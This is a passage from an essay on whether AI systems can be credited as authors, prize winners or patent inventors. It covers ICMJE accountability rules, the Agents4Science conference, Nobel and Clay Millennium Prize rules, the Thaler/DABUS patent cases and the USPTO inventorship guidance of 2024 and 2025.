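The argument does not concern what the model contributed. ICMJE lists contribution and accountability as separate conditions, so a model could meet the first and fail the second. Springer Nature's policy goes further, with a category for AI that "does introduce new intellectual content". The publisher calls AI a tool and also accepts that some of a paper's ideas may come from it. Someone who thinks that models make discoveries can therefore accept all these rules.

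Under ICMJE's conditions, a paper can have no author. Suppose a researcher asks a model to settle a conjecture, and the model finds a five-page proof, writes it up and has Lean verify it. The researcher approves the paper and agrees to answer for it. But she didn't conceive or design the proof, and there are no data to interpret, so on a strict reading she fails the condition on contribution, while the model fails the one on accountability. A journal would probably count her choice of problem and her checking as a substantial contribution, though that stretches the term. Anthropic had Claude sign its paper on invariant subspaces, which avoided the problem.

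Dead authors are a problem for the argument too. Paul Erdős died in 1996, yet his name appeared on a new paper in 2015, with two co-authors who had finished the work. Few mathematicians objected, although Erdős could neither approve the paper nor answer for it. Very large collaborations raise a different difficulty. In 2015, physicists at CERN published a measurement of the mass of the Higgs boson with 5,154 authors, none of whom could have checked the whole of it. ICMJE's conditions don't bind mathematicians or physicists, but they show where these authors differ from a model:

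| Condition | Author who died before the paper was finished | One of 5,154 physicists | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Yes | Yes, to a small part | Sometimes |
| Writing | Perhaps, in an early draft | Yes, if they commented on the draft | Yes |
| Approval | No | Yes | It can write that it approves |
| Accountability | No | Yes, with help from colleagues | No |

The 5,154 physicists come closer to meeting the ICMJE's criteria than one might expect, because the ICMJE doesn't require each author to be able to answer every question, only to make sure that someone does. It does expect members of a large group to have full confidence in one another's work, which is difficult with so many people, but a physicist who hears of a fault in a detector can at least take it to the colleagues who built it.

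A dead author such as Erdős fails the same two conditions as a model. A defender of the rules can reply that Erdős did the work knowing that others would hold him to it, and that his reputation would still suffer if it turned out to be fraudulent. A model faces no such risk, since its developer is the one who loses customers if it becomes known for inventing references. This is a good reason to treat the two differently, but it changes the principle. An author must now have been accountable when they did the work, and somebody living must be accountable for the paper today.

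In *Responsibility is not required for authorship* (2025), Neil Levy concedes that AIs can't be answerable for papers but argues that this doesn't rule them out as authors. Posthumous authorship gives his view some support, since dead authors can't answer for their papers either. If a paper needs only one person who will answer for it, the other names could record who contributed, and a model's name could be among them.

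There is still a practical case for keeping models off the byline. Readers assume that everyone listed there can be held accountable for the claims, so journals would have to tell them which names were exceptions. The human authors might also be tempted to blame the model when something went wrong. Journals could address these problems in other ways, such as by marking one author as the guarantor, and neither problem shows that a model contributed too little to be listed.

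A research agent could do part of what accountability involves. If someone asked about a suspicious figure in a paper, the agent might rerun the analysis overnight, which many co-authors wouldn't do. But no one can compel it to, and its developer may have withdrawn it by the time anyone asks.

### Papers with an AI as first author

In October 2025 an online conference called Agents4Science reversed the usual rule by requiring an AI system as the first author of every paper. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, helped organise it. AI agents wrote and reviewed the papers alongside human collaborators, according to Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?* Zou hoped to learn how well AI can do and review new research, and he thought human feedback could mostly deal with invented facts and references.

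The conference gave researchers a reason to disclose how much a model had done, which most journals don't. It tested the models' ability but not their accountability, since people worked on every paper and could answer for it. The AI's place on the byline showed only that it had done most of the work.

Even that can mislead. Scientific American describes a study of 57 AI agents by Doug Downey of Ai2 and colleagues, in which agents completed specific research tasks about 70 per cent of the time but whole projects only 1 per cent of the time. The two figures fit together better than they seem to. If a project consists of 13 tasks and each succeeds independently with probability 0.7, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.7¹³, or about 1 per cent. On average, a person would have to rescue about four of the 13. An agent that did the other nine might well be the first author by amount of work,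 although without the rescues there would have been no paper. (The agents of late 2026 are much better at long tasks, so they should need fewer rescues.)

Peer review can't settle who should be an author either. Reviewers at a machine-learning workshop gave a passing score to a paper by Sakana AI's system, The AI Scientist, based on its method and results. That score is evidence that the system can meet ICMJE's conditions on contribution and writing. But reviewers often don't know who wrote a paper, and they can't tell whether its authors would answer questions about it years later.

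### Saying what the model did

Many journals already ask for a statement of who did what, often using CRediT, a standard list of 14 roles that includes conceptualisation, software and formal analysis. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) strongly encourages such statements. A journal could allow a model to be listed under conceptualisation in the statement without naming it as an author.

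Springer Nature asks for the tool's version, the dates, the prompts and the extent of the contribution, and the Royal Society's journals may ask authors to supply prompts and outputs. Readers could learn far more from these details than from seeing "Claude" in a list of authors. If a model proposed the target in a study of liver disease, a disclosure statement could identify who chose the disease, who picked the target from the model's list and who checked the papers it cited.

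The statement should also include how many of the model's proposals failed. A model may have 30 confirmed hypotheses in published papers, but readers can't tell whether scientists tested 40 of its ideas (a 75 per cent success rate) or 4,000 (0.75 per cent). Without the number of attempts, the statement is a poor guide to whether another laboratory should use the model. Most failures are never published, so developers or funders would probably have to count them.

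An older weakness of contribution statements is that the people who award jobs and grants tend to count papers and look at the order of names. ICMJE admits that the statements don't specify the amount or quality of contribution that qualifies someone as an author. They also rely on people to be honest when honesty could lose them credit, which is another reason for journals to make concealment risky.

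ICMJE's guidance on acknowledgements doesn't suit models well. It advises journals to require written permission from everyone acknowledged, because an acknowledgement may suggest that the person endorses the paper. But it also tells authors to report AI writing assistance in the acknowledgements, and a model's permission would be meaningless. A separate statement of how the model was used avoids this problem because it doesn't thank anyone.

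### Nobel Prizes

Prizes leave out most contributors by design. According to Scientific American, only living people, organisations and institutions are eligible for a Nobel Prize, so a dead scientist can still be an author but can't normally become a laureate. In practice, the committees give the science prizes to individuals, at most three at a time. The 2013 physics prize went to Englert and Higgs, not to the thousands of physicists who found the Higgs boson.

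A model is therefore ineligible, but its discovery might still qualify. Bengt Nordén, a former chair of the Nobel Committee for Chemistry, looks for discoveries that are useful, have a large impact and open the way to further understanding. None of these criteria depends on who or what made the discovery. So far the committees have honoured the people who built AI systems. In 2024 they gave the physics prize to pioneers of neural networks and half of the chemistry prize to Hassabis and Jumper for AlphaFold.

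Some researchers have made a Nobel Prize a goal for AI. Hiroaki Kitano, the chief executive of Sony AI, proposed the Nobel Turing Challenge in 2016, which aims to build a system by 2050 that makes a discovery worthy of the prize "fully or highly autonomously". Yolanda Gil, an AI researcher at the University of Southern California, says that such a system would have to choose the questions, the experiments and the data to analyse. Ross King, who built the robot scientist Adam and helps to organise the challenge, is almost certain that AI will become good enough but is unsure whether it will take ten years or 50. Sam Rodriques of FutureHouse said in 2025 that AI would make such a discovery by 2030.

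Dashun Wang, who studies how science works, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that prizes must recognise machine contributions to discovery. Duede and Friedman cite his article as an example of people suggesting AI systems for honours, which they would not do themselves. But a committee can recognise a machine's contribution without giving the system a medal, for example by naming it in the official citation alongside the people who receive the prize money.

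The best reason to name language models in prize citations is that otherwise the winners may get credit for ideas they didn't have. The same reason applies to people such as Norman Heatley, who could have enjoyed a share of the prize for penicillin but got none. A committee that began naming language models while still leaving out people like Heatley would have its priorities backwards.

A prize can also be an incentive. Rewarding the builders of systems such as AlphaFold encourages people to build more of them, while a prize for AlphaFold itself would encourage no one, except perhaps the company that owns it.

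### The Clay Mathematics Institute's million dollars

Who wins is a more urgent question for the Clay Mathematics Institute, because AI has helped to settle two of its problems since September. Under the institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), each of the seven problems carries a prize of one million dollars. The institute will consider a solution only after mathematicians around the world have generally accepted it and at least two years have passed since its publication in a qualifying outlet. If a journal published the Riemann proof in March 2027, the institute could not consider it before March 2029.

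The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) calls the announcement of a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis "a moment of enormous historic significance". The institute expects that getting from there to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. It acknowledges that it wrote its rules when computers and formal verification were far less developed, but says that the principles behind them still hold, and that these concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding.

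Lean has verified that the proof is correct, but it can't give mathematicians an understanding of it. If mathematicians must understand a proof before they generally accept it, 17 million lines of verified code will not be enough to win the prize, which will also depend on the work of the people who explain the proof. The institute has not said whether those people could claim a share, and its update does not address whether a model, or the company that owns one, could win.

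The rules let the institute recognise people whose earlier work made a solution possible. theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on a social network for mathematicians, quoted a clause under which the institute will consider whether a solution "depends crucially on insights published prior to the solution". If it does, the institute may mention the earlier work in the prize citation or recommend including its author in the award. The poster imagined the Navier–Stokes prize going to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, because their programme had led to the success and the institute "can't give an AI the prize".

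The clause allows the institute to include people in an award for their earlier work, which suggests that somebody else is receiving it too. It doesn't clearly allow the prize to go only to the two Spanish mathematicians, as anyone who thinks they supplied the main idea might prefer. OpenAI's researchers could claim to be the other recipients because they chose the problem and directed the agents. If the institute decided that they had done too little of the mathematics, it would have to choose between rewarding only the earlier work and keeping the money.

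The institute has awarded one Millennium Prize so far, to Grigori Perelman in 2010 for proving the Poincaré conjecture. He turned it down, partly because he believed that Richard Hamilton, whose method he had used, had contributed at least as much as he had.

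## Patents and the rule that inventors are human

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for 20 years from the application. The right belongs first to the inventor, and an employer or anyone else can get it only through the inventor. A company that wants a patent on something a language model proposed therefore has to name a person as the inventor.

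### What an inventor has to do

In US law the inventor is the person who *conceives* the invention, that is, forms in the mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), the current instructions to examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), takes this definition from the courts. The idea must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research, so a goal or a research plan is not enough. Carrying out the idea, which lawyers call *reduction to practice*, doesn't normally make anyone an inventor. If an engineer designs a new hinge in full and a machinist makes it, only the engineer is the inventor.

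Patent law therefore uses a narrow sense of discovery, based on having the idea and mostly not on testing it. Systems such as Co-Scientist have their best claim to discovery in this sense. But the definition also requires a mind, and US courts have so far treated conception as something only people do.

### Thaler and DABUS

Stephen Thaler, who develops AI systems, tried to get round the rule that inventors are human by naming his system DABUS as the sole inventor in patent applications in the UK in 2018 and the US in 2019. He said that DABUS, which is not a language model, had invented a food container and a device for attracting attention. In his British application, quoted in Keystone Law's *What does the High Court decision in Thaler & DABUS mean* (2025), he said that DABUS had only general training in the field and had recognised for itself that the ideas were new. He argued that a person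 who had done the same would count as the inventor.

In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court that hears patent cases, ruled against Thaler. The judges pointed out that the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", a word that in US statutes ordinarily means a human being. The Act also refers to an inventor as "himself or herself", never "itself". The judges wrote that they did not need to consider "metaphysical matters" such as the nature of invention. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

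The UK Supreme Court reached the same result under the Patents Act 1977 in *Thaler (Appellant) v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks (Respondent)* (2023). Thaler also argued that he owned whatever DABUS invented because he owned DABUS. *The Supreme Court's Judgment in DABUS* (Lambert, 2023) compares this to the owner of a cow acquiring its calf. The judges answered that an invention is not a physical thing like a calf, and that the Act's list of everyone who can claim a patent does not include the owner of a machine.

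One judge, Lord Justice Birss, had sided with Thaler at an earlier stage. Managing IP's *AI can’t invent, UK Supreme Court rules* reports that he thought Thaler had done what the Act required by naming whoever he believed to be the inventor.

South Africa granted Thaler a patent with DABUS as the inventor in July 2021. This is weak evidence for his view, because the South African office checked only whether applications met the formal requirements and did not examine the inventions.

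None of these decisions establishes whether a machine can in fact invent. The USPTO did not challenge Thaler's account of what DABUS had done, and Lord Kitchin, who wrote the British judgment, said that the question had "never been investigated". He said in court that only a person can devise an invention, but he was interpreting a 1977 Act. He left Parliament to decide whether the law should cover advances that machines make on their own.

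### The same machine as a tool

Lord Kitchin also remarked that the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and called DABUS "a highly sophisticated tool". Thaler then tried to name himself as the inventor, but in 2025 the High Court refused because he had spent years saying he was not. Keystone Law reports that the British patent office's position was that it would not have questioned the claim if he had made it at the start.

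The German Federal Supreme Court was more accommodating and accepted an application that named Thaler as the inventor, with a note that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention. In June 2025 a Swiss court held that a person can qualify as an inventor by contributing to the data processing that leads to the invention.

Canada's Patent Appeal Board refused to accept DABUS as an inventor, saying this would be a "radical departure" from the meaning of the legislation, according to Mondaq, a legal news site. Thaler appealed in December 2025. Lenczner Slaght (2025), a Canadian law firm, notes that even if he wins, the case will not settle how much human input makes a machine's output a person's invention. Thaler had also sought US copyright for a work he credited to his software, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear that case too (Holland & Knight, 2026).

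According to Thaler, DABUS did the same things in every country. Whether he could get a patent depended largely on whether he described DABUS as an inventor or as his tool, so his losses are weak evidence about which description is correct.

### The American guidance of 2024 and 2025

Most scientists who use a model don't want to name it as the inventor. They want to know whether they can name themselves. The USPTO first answered this in *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (February 2024), which asked whether a person had contributed significantly to the invention. It borrowed three conditions, the *Pannu factors*, from a 1998 case about inventors who work together. Each inventor must:

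1. contribute significantly to the conception or reduction to practice of the invention;
2. make a contribution that is "not insignificant in quality" when measured against the whole invention; and
3. do more than explain well-known ideas to the real inventors.

The USPTO applied these conditions even to a person working alone with an AI system. It treated the system as a tool but accepted that such a tool "may perform acts that, if performed by a human, could constitute inventorship".

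In November 2025 a new director, John Squires, withdrew all of this. Under the current guidance, AI systems "are instruments used by human inventors", comparable to laboratory equipment, software and research databases. The Pannu factors now apply only when more than one person is involved. If one person uses a model, the examiner asks whether that person conceived the invention in the ordinary sense.

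Rich and Borella (2025) note that both versions of the guidance rest on the same court decisions. They see the difference as reflecting a change of administration, with examiners now encouraged to be more flexible. Neither version binds the courts. 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026) reported in November 2026 that, according to a law firm's alert, judges had not yet ruled on the new approach.

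The 2025 guidance accepts that AI systems may "generate ideas" but says that they remain tools of the person who conceived the invention, which assumes that a person conceived it.

### Who conceived the chemist's compound?

Suppose a chemist asks a language model for a compound that will block a protein involved in liver scarring. The model names one that nobody has made. She makes it by standard methods and tests it on human cells, and it blocks the protein.

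Under the 2024 guidance, she probably would not qualify as an inventor by asking the question, since recognising a problem is not conception. Making the compound or recognising that it was useful would not be enough either. She could have qualified by altering the compound in an important way, or by designing her prompt to draw out a particular solution. The model's developers could have qualified if they had trained it for this specific problem, but not merely by owning it.

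Her experiment might also have helped. In unpredictable fields such as chemistry, courts sometimes hold that nobody has conceived an invention until an experiment succeeds. The USPTO cited the case of Dr Freeman, who used an automated search to find relevant sequences in a database and then ran experiments showing which tumours produced a certain protein. That work was enough to make him a joint inventor.

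A case about the HIV drug AZT supports the opposite conclusion. Scientists at Burroughs Wellcome had the idea of using AZT against HIV, and government scientists tested the drug on infected cells. In 1994 the Federal Circuit held that, for most of the patents, the company's scientists had already conceived the invention and the tests only confirmed it. Our chemist's role is much like that of the government scientists, and the model's is much like that of the company's scientists.

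Under the 2025 guidance, whether a chemist conceived a compound that a language model proposed to her depends on what it means to form an idea. Once she has read the model's answer, she has a definite idea of the compound's complete structure and needs only ordinary skill to make it. She conceived it if having the complete idea in mind is enough, but not if she had to come up with the idea herself.

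The second reading fits the law better. US inventors must declare that they believe they are the original inventor, and courts have held that a person does not conceive an invention by adopting someone else's and appreciating it. Her lawyer could reply that those cases concern ideas taken from other people, and that a model is not a person.

The USPTO supports the tool analogy with a line of cases going back to Samuel Morse and the telegraph. In 1853 the Supreme Court said it made no difference whether an inventor got information from books or from conversation with skilled people. But Morse used what he learned to work out his own invention. If a book had named the chemist's compound and explained how to make it, the compound would not be new, and she could not patent it. The comparison with books therefore works only for a source of background knowledge, not for one that supplies the whole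 invention.

The two versions can also differ when the chemist does most of the thinking. Imagine that the patent claim, the sentence that defines what the patent covers, requires four features, and that she thought of three before the model supplied the fourth:

| Who supplied the fourth feature | 2024 guidance | 2025 guidance, read literally |
|---|---|---|
| A human colleague | Both are probably joint inventors | Both are probably joint inventors |
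| A language model | She is probably the inventor, since three features are a significant contribution | She did not conceive the complete invention, and nobody else can make up the difference |

So the newer guidance, though supposedly friendlier to applicants, could be stricter in this case. A commentary on Mondaq advises applicants to make sure at least one person conceived every feature they claim. Few examiners will find out if no one did, because the USPTO generally presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors. The issue is more likely to come up years later, when the patent's owner sues a competitor.

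### An invention with no inventor

If the chemist did not conceive the compound and the model cannot be an inventor, the compound has no inventor. The 2024 guidance stated that the applicant must then cancel or change the claim. The 2025 guidance doesn't discuss this outcome, but it keeps both rules that produce it.

A granted patent can also be lost if it omits an inventor. In April 2026 the Federal Circuit decided *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, a dispute over railings. Fortress had left a co-inventor off two patents. Schmitz (2026) explains that a court cannot correct such a mistake unless the missing person has notice and a chance to be heard. Fortress could not meet that condition, so it lost both patents.

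Nobody in that case had used AI to invent anything, and a company that leaves a model off its patent application has not omitted an inventor in the legal sense. The company does take a risk if it names a person who did not conceive the invention, because there may be no other person to name instead. In its alert, the law firm warned that a single claim without a human inventor might invalidate an entire patent, including the claims that people did conceive. The firm expects defendants to start arguing that no human invented the product they copied.

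The alert recommends keeping records of prompts. A prompt that gives the model genetic data from particular cancer patients and tells it to find genes that meet stated conditions helps show that a person directed the work. A request to find every possible treatment in all the cancer data doesn't help show this, so the company would need evidence of creative selection or testing afterwards. But the records can also help a defendant, who may be able to obtain them in court. As with journal papers, the people who know most about the model's part have a reason to play it down.

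### Should such inventions go without patents?

Defenders of the human requirement say that patents exist to encourage people to invent, and that machines need no encouragement. The 2024 guidance added that patents on ideas no human conceived could restrict the use of technology and hinder later human inventors. Such patents might also reward companies more for their computing power than for their ingenuity. If a hundred laboratories can ask the same model the same question, giving a patent to the first one to ask does little for the public.

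Thaler's supporters answer that the encouragement is for the people who build and use the machines. ThePrint quotes a brief by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig and other academics, who told the US Supreme Court that excluding AI inventions "jeopardizes billions" of dollars of investment. The Federal Circuit had called Thaler's own policy arguments speculative. They were, but the argument is stronger for medicines than for food containers. Clinical trials can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, whoever thought of the drug, and a company may not pay for them if competitors can copy the result. (US law does protect a new drug from generic competition for some years without a patent, though usually for less time.)

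Patents also require inventors to publish how their inventions work. The law firm's alert suggests keeping some machine-made inventions as trade secrets instead. A company can hardly hide the structure of a medicine it sells, but it can keep a better manufacturing method secret, and other researchers would then learn nothing from it.

The case for protecting the investment in trials is stronger than the case for calling the chemist an inventor. Legislators could protect that investment directly by giving a limited right to whoever tests a machine's proposal and shows that it works. They could also give the patent to the machine's owner, though Lambert thinks governments would probably want to agree on such a change internationally. Thaler owned DABUS and ran it himself, so the question of what happens when the owner and the user are different people never arose in his cases. The chemist rents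 her model from a company, and under a rule that favoured owners, that company could claim her compound without knowing that she had asked for it.
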